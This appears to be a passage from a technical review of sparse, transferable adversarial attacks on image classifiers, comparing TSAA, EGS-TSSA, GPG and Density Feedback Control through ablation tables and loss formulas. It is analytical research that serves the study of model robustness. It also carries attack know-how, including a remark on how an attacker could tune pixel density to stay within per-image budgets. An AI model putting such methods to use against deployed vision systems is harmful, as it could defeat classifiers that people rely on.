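He and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding only some entries in each training step. For each pixel, TSAA rounds ϱ with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps the fractional value. Gradients from the mask reach the second decoder only through the unrounded entries. One sentence in their paper says the opposite, but it contradicts their own rule, and a rounded entry has no useful gradient anyway.

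Suppose the second decoder outputs 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for four pixels, and TSAA randomly selects the first and third for rounding. The mask is then (1, 0.6, 0, 0.1). The adversarial and sparse losses can adjust the second and fourth entries, and a later step will probably round different entries. The quantization loss affects only the rounded entries, because ϱ and m are identical wherever TSAA kept the fractional value. It pulls 0.9 towards 1 and 0.3 towards 0. After training, TSAA rounds every entry, and the mask becomes (1, 1, 0, 0).

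He and colleagues tested the parts by changing them one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the source and no cap.

| Version | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| No rounding during training | 0.47% | 19.92% | 29.06% | 50.88% | 21.44% |
| Straight-through estimator | 3.26% | 39.30% | 50.06% | 71.36% | 38.16% |
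| No quantization loss | 0.93% | 53.04% | 51.94% | 75.98% | 40.92% |

Trained without rounding, the generator was just as sparse but fooled the source model only a third as often. It had learned to rely on fractional masks, which the final rounding destroyed. The straight-through estimator, a standard technique for networks with rounded values, rounds every entry but computes gradients as if it hadn't. With this estimator, the generator changed seven times as many pixels as with TSAA's method and still did worse on all four networks. Removing the quantization loss did less harm but doubled the density. Without the sparse loss, the generator changed every pixel.

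### Transfer without an amplitude cap

A density of 0.46% is about 411 pixels on Inception-v3's input. TSAA's transfer rates are roughly three to four times those of the best gradient attacks in He and colleagues' uncapped comparison, and those attacks changed slightly more pixels.

TSAA took 6 milliseconds per image, while PGD0 and the stronger version of GreedyFool took about a minute. The 6 milliseconds exclude the time spent training the generator on the whole ImageNet training set, so the saving matters mainly to someone who attacks many images.

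Results were less uniform with ResNet-50 as the source. At a density of 0.59%, TSAA fooled ResNet-50 on 79.04% of images, VGG-16 on 85.96% and DenseNet-161 on 60.18%, but Inception-v3 on only 25.90%, compared with 29.12% for GreedyFool at a density of 0.75%. With a cap of 10, TSAA fooled Inception-v3 on 9.20% of images, compared with 11% to 12% for PGD0 and the stronger versions of SparseFool and GreedyFool.

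He and colleagues suspect that the difference in image size between the two networks is responsible. The same difference applied to the gradient attacks, but they still transferred to Inception-v3. If size is the reason, the generator's patterns must depend on it more than the gradient attacks' patterns do. Training a generator on randomly resized images would test this.

### The near failure of targeted attacks

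He and colleagues also trained TSAA to make Inception-v3 give one chosen label, again without a cap.

| Chosen label | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vulture" | 0.79% | 34.28% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| "bubble" | 0.55% | 35.38% | 10.38% | 9.08% | 3.66% |

The "vulture" attack worked on a third of the images on the source model but almost never on other models. The "bubble" attack did better, but PGD0's results had already suggested that some networks may classify any image with scattered extreme pixels as "bubble". Two classes out of 1,000 are too few to estimate how often targeted attacks transfer in general.

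Dense generators have had more success. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) report that their generator's targeted attacks transferred from a VGG19 to a WideResNet on 32.63% of ImageNet images, four times the rate of the best earlier generator. They argue that targeted attacks usually fail to transfer because they rely on the source model's class boundaries, which differ from model to model. Their generator instead learns to make the network's representations of the altered images, as a group, resemble those of target-class images.

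TSAA's targeted loss compares the chosen class's logit with the highest other logit, so it uses the kind of boundary information that Naseer and colleagues consider unreliable. Its poor targeted results may come from this loss as much as from the small number of pixels it changes. Separating the two effects would require training a sparse generator with Naseer and colleagues' loss.

### How transfer depends on density

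With the change to each pixel capped at 10, He and colleagues trained TSAA with four different penalties per changed pixel and compared it with two dense generators, generative adversarial perturbations (GAP, 2018) and cross-domain perturbations (2019). Inception-v3 was the source model throughout.

| Generator | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
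| Cross-domain perturbations | 99.91% | 98.10% | 88.96% | 95.86% | 83.76% |
| GAP | 98.98% | 91.62% | 82.42% | 86.26% | 72.14% |
| TSAA | 39.26% | 99.06% | 86.84% | 90.54% | 76.82% |
| TSAA | 27.54% | 97.82% | 70.90% | 75.82% | 54.34% |
| TSAA | 14.47% | 87.72% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
| TSAA | 7.98% | 71.36% | 32.82% | 36.00% | 20.60% |

When it changed 39.26% of the pixels, TSAA transferred better than GAP to every target and nearly as well as the other dense generator to ResNet-50. He and colleagues conclude that many of the changes in a dense perturbation are redundant, and that sparse adversarial examples can transfer as well as dense ones. They are right about the redundancy, which fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose attention-based attack gained little from changing more than about 60% of the pixels. But few people would call a perturbation sparse when it changes 39%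 of the pixels, or about 35,000 of them.

Below that level, transfer drops quickly. TSAA's transfer rate to ResNet-50 fell by 1.4 to 2 percentage points for each percentage point reduction in density. Between the highest and the lowest density, success on the source model fell by only 28%, while transfer fell by 62% on ResNet-50 and by 73% on DenseNet-161. An evaluator who looked only at the source model would badly underestimate how much the smaller budget weakens the attack.

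Even so, the generator used its budget far better than the gradient attacks did. At a density of about 14.5% under the same cap, TSAA fooled ResNet-50 more than four times as often as PGD0. If both attacks use most of the cap, their perturbations are similar in size, so TSAA's advantage must come from which pixels it changes and in which direction.

The curve applies only to a cap of 10. TSAA transferred to ResNet-50 more often with 0.46% of the pixels and no cap than with 14.47% of the pixels and the cap. The uncapped perturbation can have a root-mean-square size of up to about 17, whereas the capped one can't exceed 3.8. The densities in the table are averages, not per-image limits.

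### Does training on many images prevent overfitting?

He and colleagues expected training on many images to reduce overfitting. When they compared this approach with training generators on a single test image, the other two targets showed the same pattern as ResNet-50, discussed earlier.

| Training images | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
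| One | 0.47% | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |
| Whole training set | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

Training on the whole set raised transfer by about 20 points on all three targets, which is good evidence that data helps.

This result is weaker evidence that the mechanism is overfitting, because the adversarial loss could also explain it. With κ = 0, that loss stops decreasing once an image crosses the source model's boundary, while the sparse loss keeps removing pixels. A generator trained on a single image will therefore tend to finish just past the boundary, where perturbations transfer poorly. A generator trained on the whole set can't be fitted to each image so precisely. It will fall short on some images and overshoot on others, which would also produce lower source success and higher transfer. Measuring how far each version pushed its images past the boundary would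 show whether this happened. Another test would be whether raising κ for the single-image version brings its transfer rate up to that of the other version.

He and colleagues didn't test training sets of intermediate size either, so it's unclear whether most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred images or keeps growing up to the full set. An attacker with little data would need to know this.

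The generator's design may also improve transfer, which could explain why even the single-image version transferred better than PGD0. PGD0 can set every pixel independently, whereas a convolutional generator reuses the same filters across the image. The generator's perturbations may therefore be more regular and contain fewer details that affect only the source model, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

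### Guiding the values with PGD perturbations

TSAA learns its values only from the source model's verdict on the finished image. Gradient Perturbation Guidance (GPG), which Jiang, Wang and colleagues published in 2026, gives the generator more direct instruction. Song and Jung write the training objective of TSAA, GPG and similar generators in a common form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; \lambda) = \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{spa}(\theta)$$

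L_spa penalises the number of selected pixels, and λ weights this penalty. According to Song and Jung, GPG improves transfer by training the generator to produce values that resemble class-specific perturbations made by projected gradient descent (PGD).

A PGD perturbation specifies a direction for every colour value. If it raises a pixel's red value by 10 and the generator's current output lowers it by 4, the guidance pulls the output upwards. The generator produces a value for every pixel before the mask removes most of them, so the guidance can also train values at pixels the mask currently leaves out. If the mask later selects such a pixel, it may already have a useful value. The unprojected version of sPGD has a similar advantage.

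The guidance is risky because ordinary PGD perturbations computed on one network tend to overfit. Making them specific to a class instead of a single image may reduce the overfitting, since a pattern that works for many pictures of dogs can't depend much on the details of any one picture. It can still depend on peculiarities in how the source model recognises dogs.

Jiang and colleagues train GPG in four stages. After a warm-up, they lower the density, let the generator stabilise, and then fine-tune it with an adjusted λ. When Song and Jung reproduced this schedule, they set λ to zero for the first three of 15 epochs (passes through the training images). The generator therefore first learns an attack without any pressure to be sparse, and must then stop perturbing most pixels. Lin and colleagues' method similarly starts with a dense perturbation and thins it out, but for single images.

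In Song and Jung's retest, with ResNet-50 as the source and a cap of 10, GPG fooled the five convolutional targets on an average of 33.0% of images at a mean density of 11.7%, while TSAA fooled them on 25.2% at a mean density of 10.9%. GPG also succeeded more often on the source model, so the guidance seems to strengthen the attack on the source as well as the targets. However, the retest compared complete attacks, and the slightly higher density favoured GPG, so it is uncertain how much the guidance itself contributed.

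### Shared weakness or general damage?

In TSAA's uncapped results, perturbations computed on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than Inception-v3 itself, and VGG-16 far more often. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 also fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50 itself.

The generator may have found features that all these networks use, with VGG-16 depending on them most. Alternatively, a few hundred strongly altered pixels may damage an image enough to confuse a fragile network, whatever the source model was. If so, the transfer rate would partly measure the target's sensitivity to corrupted images.

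Several results suggest general damage. VGG-16's error rate was almost the same for both sources (85.94% and 85.96%), as expected if the source hardly mattered. The generator that He and colleagues trained without rounding fooled its own source on only 19.92% of images but VGG-16 on 50.88%. And under a cap of 10, where each change is faint, every TSAA generator fooled its source more often than any target.

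General damage can't be the whole explanation, though. DenseNet-161's error rate depended on the source model, at 46.22% with Inception-v3 and 60.18% with ResNet-50. The uncapped gradient attacks also made strong changes to about half a percent of the pixels, but they fooled VGG-16 far less often than TSAA did, so the arrangement of the changed pixels must matter. A generator could still have learned an arrangement that disrupts almost any convolutional network, such as evenly spaced bright dots, without using features of particular objects.

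A random-pixel control would help to decide between these explanations, but He and colleagues report none for TSAA either.

The closest substitute comes from Song and Jung, who studied how GPG's mask changes during training. After each epoch, they enlarged the mask of the generator's current perturbation by either restoring the pixels dropped since the previous epoch or adding the same number of random pixels that were in neither epoch's mask. Either way, the added pixels took the values that the generator had produced for them. At the end of training, the perturbation covered 11.69% of the pixels and fooled ten target networks on 21.03% of images on average. Restoring the dropped pixels, another 4.37% of the image, raised the fooling rate by 6.33 points, while adding random pixels raised it by only 0.90. Over the ten epochs they examined, restored pixels added 6.09 to 9.17 points and random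 ones 0.90 to 2.18. In GPG generators that they trained with a different density control, adding random pixels slightly lowered the rate.

Under a cap of 10, the number of altered pixels explains little of the transfer. The comparison may exaggerate the importance of position, because the generator had recently used the dropped pixels and had probably learned better values for them than for pixels it seldom selects. It also adds random pixels to a perturbation that already works rather than testing them alone. Most importantly, it does not cover attacks without a cap, which are the ones that raised the suspicion of general damage.

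A full control for TSAA would test three altered versions of each perturbation. The first would move the selected pixels to random positions but keep their values, to show how much the positions contribute. The second would keep the positions but shuffle the values among them, to show how much the placement of the values contributes. The third would apply the perturbation made for one image to a different image. If that fooled the target models almost as often, the generator would have learned something close to a universal pattern, and its success would depend little on the content of each image.

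## Controlling which pixels and how many a generator changes

TSAA and GPG learn their own masks, which the attacker influences mainly through λ, the weight on the number of changed pixels. This weight doesn't control where the pixels lie, and its effect on their number is hard to predict. EGS-TSSA confines the changes to parts of the image that matter to the source model. Density Feedback Control adjusts λ during training until the generator changes the intended share of pixels.

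### Choosing blocks by their importance to the source model

Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training*, began by observing that TSAA's masks differ greatly between source models. According to their *Supplementary Materials* (2024), a generator trained on Inception-v3 changes regions that matter for classification, while one trained on ResNet-50 changes regions near the image border. The researchers expected changes to transfer better if they were made in regions that several networks rely on.

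EGS-TSSA divides the image into square blocks, 13 × 13 pixels for Inception-v3 and 8 × 8 for ResNet-50. It runs the clean image through the source model and takes the grids of numbers that one intermediate layer outputs, called feature maps. From these it computes an importance F for every pixel and a score for every block:

$$F = \mathrm{up}\Big(\sum_d w_d\, A^{(d)}\Big), \quad w_d = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Grad}^{(d)}_{i,j} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{score}_{p,q} = \|F_{G_{p,q}}\|_2$$

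A^(d) is feature map d, and Grad^(d) is the gradient at each of its positions. The weight w_d is therefore large if the map strongly affects the model's output. The function "up" enlarges the weighted sum to the size of the image, and G_p,q is the set of pixels in block (p, q). A block of four pixels with importances (3, 4, 0, 0) scores 5, and a block with (2, 2, 2, 2) scores 4.

A block with (−3, −4, 0, 0) also scores 5, because squaring removes the signs. The score is based on Grad-CAM, a visualisation method that normally sets negative values to zero. Ming and colleagues' formula does not include this step, so EGS-TSSA may also keep blocks that count against the predicted class.

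The attack keeps the highest-scoring 60% of blocks, a share that Ming and colleagues chose after preliminary experiments. For ResNet-50, that is about 470 of 784 blocks, or 30,000 pixels. At a density of 10%, the generator changes one in six of those pixels. The block mask therefore excludes the less important regions, while the usual penalty on each changed pixel accounts for most of the sparsity.

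EGS-TSSA trains with TSAA's random rounding, except that any entry rounded outside the kept blocks becomes 0. Entries left unrounded in a training step keep their fractional values, even outside the kept blocks, so the block mask is strictly enforced only after training, when EGS-TSSA rounds every entry.

A smoothness loss replaces TSAA's quantization loss and comes in two versions. With c as the block mask and ϱ as the decoder's output before rounding, they are

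$$\mathcal{L}_{hard} = \|c \odot (\varrho - m)\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{soft} = \mathcal{L}_{hard} + \|(1 - c) \odot \varrho\|_2^2$$

The hard loss ignores everything outside the kept blocks. The soft loss also pulls the output outside those blocks towards zero, which should concentrate the perturbation inside them. Yet Ming and colleagues report that the soft loss produced more scattered changes and describe it as giving the generator more freedom outside the blocks, which the formula alone doesn't explain.

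### Training in two stages

When Ming and colleagues applied the full pixel penalty from the start, the mask emptied within a few training steps. Removing pixels lowers the total loss immediately, while learning to perturb them effectively takes much longer. Once the mask is empty, there is no perturbation left to improve. A smaller penalty avoided this but left too many pixels in the mask.

They therefore train in two stages. The first sets the pixel penalty to zero and gives the smoothness loss a small weight, so the generator can search for vulnerable positions with only mild guidance from the block mask. The second adds the pixel penalty and gives the smoothness loss a much larger weight. GPG's warm-up serves the same purpose.

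### ImageNet results

Ming and colleagues compared EGS-TSSA with TSAA at nearly equal average densities. The table shows the soft version, which usually did better. Italics mark success on the source model.

| Source | Cap | Attack | Density | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 10 | TSAA | 14.47% | *87.72%* | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
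| Inception-v3 | 10 | EGS-TSSA | 14.14% | *91.66%* | 47.42% | 57.16% | 39.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | TSAA | 10.52% | 9.20% | *72.90%* | 39.48% | 51.18% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | EGS-TSSA | 10.52% | 14.78% | *91.26%* | 57.66% | 44.86% |
| Inception-v3 | none | TSAA | 0.46% | *61.24%* | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| Inception-v3 | none | EGS-TSSA | 0.45% | *72.02%* | 67.86% | 86.68% | 47.06% |
| ResNet-50 | none | TSAA | 0.59% | 25.90% | *79.04%* | 85.96% | 60.18% |
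| ResNet-50 | none | EGS-TSSA | 0.59% | 41.62% | *84.08%* | 82.76% | 61.78% |

EGS-TSSA had the higher transfer rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. Without a cap, it also eliminated TSAA's disadvantage against GreedyFool on Inception-v3. The attack became stronger on the source model too, so using the block mask to improve transfer didn't reduce source success.

The clearest exception is DenseNet-161 under a cap of 10 with ResNet-50 as the source. EGS-TSSA fooled it on 44.86% of images with the soft loss and 39.90% with the hard loss, compared with 51.18% for TSAA. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the change in ResNet-50's perturbation pattern, which they say now suits VGG-16 better than DenseNet-161, but this explanation mostly restates the result.

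When TSAA used ResNet-50 as the source, all four networks most often labelled the altered images "jigsaw puzzle". With EGS-TSSA, the errors spread over many labels, and the most common one differed between networks. TSAA had apparently found a pattern that pushes almost any picture towards one class, and DenseNet-161 was highly susceptible to it. EGS-TSSA lost that pattern by moving the changes away from the border.

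In targeted attacks without a cap, with Inception-v3 as the source, EGS-TSSA made the three other networks classify an average of 37.65% of images as "bubble", compared with 7.71% for TSAA. The improvement is large, but some networks seem to classify scattered extreme pixels as "bubble" anyway. The target "vulture", on which TSAA almost never transferred, would have been a better test.

The gains were smaller on the four transformers that Ming and colleagues tested with the uncapped perturbations. The average transfer rate rose from 16.40% to 18.44% with Inception-v3 as the source and from 11.43% to 14.08% with ResNet-50, and most of the rise came from ViT-S/32. The researchers suspect that cutting the image into patches destroys the structure of the perturbation. None of their tests isolates this effect, and for Inception-v3 they also had to shrink the altered images from 299 to 224 pixels,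 which blurs the changes.

EGS-TSSA and TSAA differ in training schedule and losses as well as locations, so these results can't show how much the choice of blocks contributes. Song and Jung's comparison is better because they trained both attacks with the same kind of staged schedule. With ResNet-50 as the source, EGS-TSSA averaged 29.24% on five convolutional targets and TSAA 25.23%, at slightly lower density. DenseNet-161 was no longer an exception, with 32.16% for EGS-TSSA and 28.71% for TSAA. Separating the value of the chosen regions from the effect of having fewer regions to choose from would still require testing a generator restricted to randomly chosen blocks.

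### Adjusting the penalty from the measured density

With a fixed λ, the attacker has to find the value that gives the desired density by trial and error, and density doesn't fall evenly as λ rises. In the four capped TSAA runs by He and colleagues, doubling λ from 0.000005 to 0.00001 cut the density by about 12 percentage points. Increasing λ another tenfold cut it by only 13 points, but then doubling λ to 0.0002 nearly halved the density. The effect of λ also differs between attacks and changes as the generator trains.

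Density Feedback Control (DFC), by Song and Jung, leaves the generator and its losses alone and changes only λ. During each epoch, it keeps λ fixed and records the average density ρ_t of the rounded masks. At the end of the epoch, it computes the error relative to the wanted density ρ*:

$$e_t = \frac{\rho_t - \rho^*}{\rho^*}$$

It then makes two updates:

$$v_{t+1} = (1 - c)\, v_t + \kappa\, e_t \qquad\qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_t + v_{t+1})$$

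The gain κ sets how strongly λ responds to the error. The term v carries part of the previous adjustment forward, like momentum in a gradient attack, and the damping c sets how quickly that part fades.

Suppose the target is 10%, λ starts at 0.0002, κ is 0.0001, c is 0.5 and v starts at zero. If the generator changes 15% of the pixels in the first epoch, the error is 0.5, so the adjustment v is 0.00005 and λ rises to 0.00025. If the density drops to 8% in the next epoch, the error is −0.2. Half of the old adjustment, 0.000025, remains, and the error subtracts 0.00002, so v is 0.000005. λ rises again, to 0.000255, although the density is already below the target. If the density stays at 8% for another epoch, v becomes −0.0000175 and λ falls to 0.0002375. With c = 1, there would be no momentum, and λ would have fallen to 0.00023 after the first epoch at 8%.

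The controller corrects more strongly when the generator changes too many pixels than when it changes too few. With a target of 10%, the error ranges from −1, when the generator changes no pixels, to 9, when it changes every pixel. Ignoring momentum, one epoch at full density raises λ as much as nine epochs at zero density would lower it. Training starts with two epochs at λ = 0, so the density is high when the controller takes over, and λ rises steeply.

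DFC reduces manual tuning but doesn't eliminate it, because the initial λ still affects the gain κ. Song and Jung set κ to the largest power of ten that doesn't exceed the initial λ, so an initial value of 0.0001 gives a gain of 0.0001, but 0.00009 gives 0.00001. For TSAA, the default initial value of 0.0001 drove the density to zero after the warm-up, and they had to lower it to 0.00005.

With c = 1, the rule is a standard way to enforce a constraint, in which training alternates between improving the model and updating the weight on the constraint. Ming and colleagues decided against a related method for EGS-TSSA because of convergence problems. They wanted to control blocks and single pixels at once, which is harder than controlling one average. DFC brought all three generators to within one percentage point of 10%.

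### Transfer with and without feedback

Song and Jung trained each generator for 15 epochs on ResNet-50 with a cap of 10, once with a fixed λ in each training stage and once with DFC at c = 0.5. They tested them all on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Attack | Density | Source success | Mean transfer, five convolutional targets | Mean transfer, five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 11.69% | 80.67% | 32.99% | 9.08% |
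| GPG with DFC | 10.82% | 83.12% | 42.09% | 13.45% |
| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.41% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
| TSAA with DFC | 9.99% | 84.63% | 40.83% | 12.65% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.81% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 10.89% | 87.54% | 29.54% | 8.47% |

GPG and TSAA transferred considerably better with feedback, although they changed fewer pixels. TSAA with DFC also transferred better than the newer GPG with a fixed λ. EGS-TSSA's results hardly changed. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between targets.

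| Target | GPG | GPG with DFC | TSAA | TSAA with DFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 18.44% | 13.52% | 13.47% | 11.92% |
| VGG-16 | 42.49% | 37.89% | 39.45% | 38.60% |
| DenseNet-161 | 35.80% | 62.90% | 28.71% | 59.13% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 54.73% | 73.75% | 32.30% | 75.33% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 13.50% | 22.41% | 12.22% | 19.15% |
| ViT-S | 8.78% | 16.81% | 9.77% | 16.22% |
| DeiT-S | 5.60% | 9.64% | 4.68% | 9.95% |
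| TNT-S | 10.49% | 23.58% | 7.21% | 19.20% |
| Swin-T | 9.43% | 7.49% | 8.06% | 7.48% |
| Twins-S | 11.12% | 9.70% | 7.66% | 10.41% |

With feedback, both attacks did worse on Inception-v3, VGG-16 and Swin-T, and GPG also did worse on Twins-S. Among the convolutional targets, nearly all of the gain was on DenseNet-161 and Wide ResNet-50, which the gradient attacks from ResNet-50 also fooled most often. On the other three convolutional targets, feedback changed GPG's average from 24.8% to 24.6% and TSAA's from 21.7% to 23.2%.

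DFC does more than fit the perturbation more closely to ResNet-50 and its relatives, because it also helps against transformers that have little in common with ResNet-50. The error rates of ViT-S, DeiT-S and TNT-S rose by 70% or more in relative terms with GPG, and two of the three rose by even larger factors with TSAA. It is unclear why feedback helps on these three and not on Swin-T.

### How the density approaches the target

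Song and Jung measured GPG's density and transfer at each epoch. With a fixed λ, density stayed between 15% and 18% for most of training. They raised λ for the last three epochs, and density fell towards its intended level. Average transfer across all ten targets dropped from 24.65% to 19.93% in a single epoch and ended at 21.03%.

With DFC at c = 0.5, the density fell to 4.18% by the sixth epoch, then rose again as λ relaxed. The transfer rate also rose, from 17.07% in the sixth epoch to 27.08% in the eleventh, when the density was 9.91%. In the eleventh epoch, the generator with a fixed λ changed 15.26% of the pixels, but its attacks transferred on only 23.22% of images.

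Approaching the target from below may help because the generator adds useful positions instead of giving up ones it already uses. The test described earlier, in which Song and Jung restored recently dropped pixels, fits this idea. With a fixed λ, restoring them raised transfer by at least 6 points in every epoch. With DFC at c = 0.5, the generator replaced an even larger share of its pixels per epoch, but restoring the dropped ones added only 0.3 to 3.3 points, so they were evidently less valuable.

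The momentum term contributes little. At c = 1, the density stayed within one point of the target from the eighth epoch onwards, and GPG's final transfer rate was 27.72%, compared with 27.76% at c = 0.5. At c = 0.25, the rate was 29.91%, but the density was 12.63%, outside the intended range. At c = 1, the density never fell below 8% after the fifth epoch, so a deep dip doesn't seem necessary.

### The ranking reverses under a per-image budget

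All these densities are averages. Song and Jung also scored the attacks under a strict pixel budget for each image, counting an attack that exceeded it as a failure even if it fooled the target. They ran the gradient attacks separately for each budget. The rates are averages over all ten targets.

| Attack | At most 10% | At most 11% | At most 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 12.82% | 13.12% | 13.65% |
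| sPGD, projected | 10.06% | 10.36% | 10.75% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 13.60% | 14.25% | 14.81% |
| GPG | 7.95% | 10.81% | 13.51% |
| GPG with DFC | 13.74% | 16.82% | 19.63% |
| TSAA | 6.41% | 8.94% | 11.41% |
| TSAA with DFC | 15.72% | 19.25% | 22.19% |
| EGS-TSSA | 9.48% | 11.57% | 13.43% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 8.96% | 11.16% | 13.30% |

With a fixed λ, GPG and TSAA transferred better than every gradient attack when only the average density counted. Under a budget of 10% per image, they transferred worse than PGD0 and both versions of sPGD. More than 60% of the perturbations from GPG and TSAA exceeded the budget and counted as failures. PGD0 and sPGD had no such failures, since they enforce the budget on every image.

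With DFC, TSAA regained the lead. GPG with DFC led unprojected sPGD by only 0.14 points at 10%, which is too small to mean much when the gradient attacks were tested on 5,000 images, but its lead was clear at 11% and 12%. Feedback controls only the average, however, so a strict budget still greatly reduces these generators' transfer rates. Without a strict budget, GPG with DFC transferred at 27.76%, about twice its rate under the 10% budget.

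The strict count penalizes any generator trained for an average of exactly 10%, because many of its perturbations will exceed 10%. An attacker who knew the limit could aim for a lower average, perhaps 7%, or remove the least useful pixels from each perturbation that is too large. Either change would weaken the attack somewhat but keep more images within the budget. Song and Jung similarly suggest that DFC control a high percentile of the per-image densities instead of their mean.

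### More images within the budget, or better perturbations?

DFC can raise the score under a budget by bringing more perturbations below the limit or by making them more effective. To separate the two, Song and Jung record whether each perturbation meets the budget (b = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and whether it fools the target regardless of the budget (s = 1 or 0). If Δ stands for the value with DFC minus the value without it, and a bar for the average of those two values, the difference in score over N images is

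$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta b_i\,\bar{s}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta s_i\,\bar{b}_i$$

The left sum is the density effect, and the right sum is the success effect. If both generators fool the target on an image but only the one with DFC meets the budget, the whole gain counts toward the density effect. If both meet the budget but only the one with DFC fools the target, the whole gain counts toward the success effect. If the generator with DFC does both and the other does neither, half the gain counts toward each effect.

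| Attack | Change in score at 10% | Density effect | Success effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | +5.78 points | +2.60 | +3.19 |
| TSAA | +9.31 points | +3.79 | +5.52 |
| EGS-TSSA | −0.53 points | −0.51 | −0.01 |

For GPG and TSAA, more than half of the gain from DFC came from better perturbations. On images where the versions with and without DFC both met the pixel budget, DFC raised TSAA's transfer rate from 18.76% to 31.99% and GPG's from 26.64% to 35.52%. On images where only TSAA with DFC stayed within the budget, it fooled the target 33.59% of the time, compared with 18.24% for plain TSAA, which changed more pixels.

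The density effect is less impressive because it largely reflects the density at which each training run ended. The runs with a fixed λ ended at 11.69% for GPG and 10.86% for TSAA, and a slightly higher λ would have brought more of their images below the limit. For EGS-TSSA, the run with DFC ended at a higher density than the run without it, and the effect was negative.

### Why feedback doesn't help EGS-TSSA

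The block mask and DFC each improve TSAA, but together they do worse than DFC alone. Under the 10% budget, adding the block mask to plain TSAA raised its score by 3.07 points, 2.14 of them from the mask's effect on density. The mask raised the share of perturbations within the budget from 37.40% to 48.93%. Adding the mask to TSAA with DFC lowered the score by 6.76 points, 5.20 of them from lower attack success.

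EGS-TSSA computes the allowed blocks from the clean image and the fixed source model, so λ does not affect them. When DFC relaxes the penalty, the generator can change more pixels, but only inside these blocks. Song and Jung conclude that the mask is no longer needed to control density when DFC is used, but that it still restricts where the changes occur.

They checked this by testing EGS-TSSA's perturbations, with recently dropped pixels restored, before and after applying the block mask. The generator trained with DFC transferred better than the one trained without it before the mask (25.36% compared with 22.44%), but slightly worse after it (16.74% compared with 17.19%). The improvement from DFC therefore depended on pixels outside the allowed blocks. But the mask also reduces the number of changed pixels, and the generator with DFC may have lost more of them. Removing the same number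 of pixels at random would show how much of the drop is due to location.

These results may also explain the DenseNet-161 exception. TSAA trained on ResNet-50 tends to change pixels at the border of the image, and in the original tests DenseNet-161 was more vulnerable to that pattern than to EGS-TSSA's. In the retest, TSAA with DFC fooled DenseNet-161 on 59.13% of images, while EGS-TSSA with DFC fooled it on 34.53%. DFC may have led the generator back to border patterns that the block mask prevents. A map of where TSAA with DFC changes pixels would show whether this happened.

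The training settings are another possible cause. In the runs without DFC, Song and Jung raised λ for GPG and TSAA in the last three epochs but lowered it for EGS-TSSA, from 0.00008 to 0.00002. If relaxing the penalty late in training is what improves transfer, EGS-TSSA already had that benefit without DFC, so DFC had less to add.

### How much of the gain comes from the feedback

The gain also depends on how well the generators without DFC were trained. In He and colleagues' original tests, TSAA transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-161 on 51.18% of images at a density of 10.52%. In the retest, plain TSAA reached only 28.71% at 10.86%. The training must have differed in some way that matters, since the gradient attacks gave similar results in both studies and differences between the test images can therefore hardly explain the gap.

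On the three targets that both studies share (Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161), TSAA's transfer rate averaged 33.3% in the original tests and 27.2% when it was retrained for the retest. With DFC it averaged 36.6%, about 9 points above the retrained TSAA but only about 3 above the original. EGS-TSSA, as Ming and colleagues trained it, averaged 39.1% on the same targets, more than any generator in the retest, with or without DFC.

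Song and Jung used one source model, one dataset and one target density, and the epoch-by-epoch results come from a single random seed of GPG. Results could vary considerably between runs by chance. Even within the run with c = 1, transfer varied between 26.17% and 28.11% over the last eight epochs while the density barely changed. The differences for EGS-TSSA are much smaller than this variation, but GPG's gain of 6.7 points over ten targets is much larger.

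A better test of the feedback itself would compare it with a fixed schedule that first raises λ and then lowers it, using several seeds for each. If the schedule produced equally transferable attacks, the benefit would come from approaching the target density from below, and DFC's main advantage would be finding a suitable λ without repeated training runs.

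## One sparse perturbation for many images and models

A universal perturbation is the same for every image. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, computed patterns that change about 5% of the pixels and found that many of them also fool networks of other designs. They believe that sparsity itself helps transfer, but the first-order model described earlier suggests that it hurts transfer when the amplitude is the same.

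### Disturbing a hidden layer

The attack builds on a dense attack from *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017). It disturbs a hidden layer (any layer between the image and the final output) instead of raising the loss. The idea is that a large disturbance early in the network will spread through the later layers and change the label.

If f(x) is the list of numbers that the hidden layer outputs for image x, the Jacobian J(x) is a table with one row for each of these numbers and one column for each colour value in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which one hidden number changes with one colour value. A small perturbation δ therefore changes the layer's output by about J(x)δ. The (p, q)-singular vector of J is the direction that disturbs the output most:

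$$v^* = \arg\max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q$$

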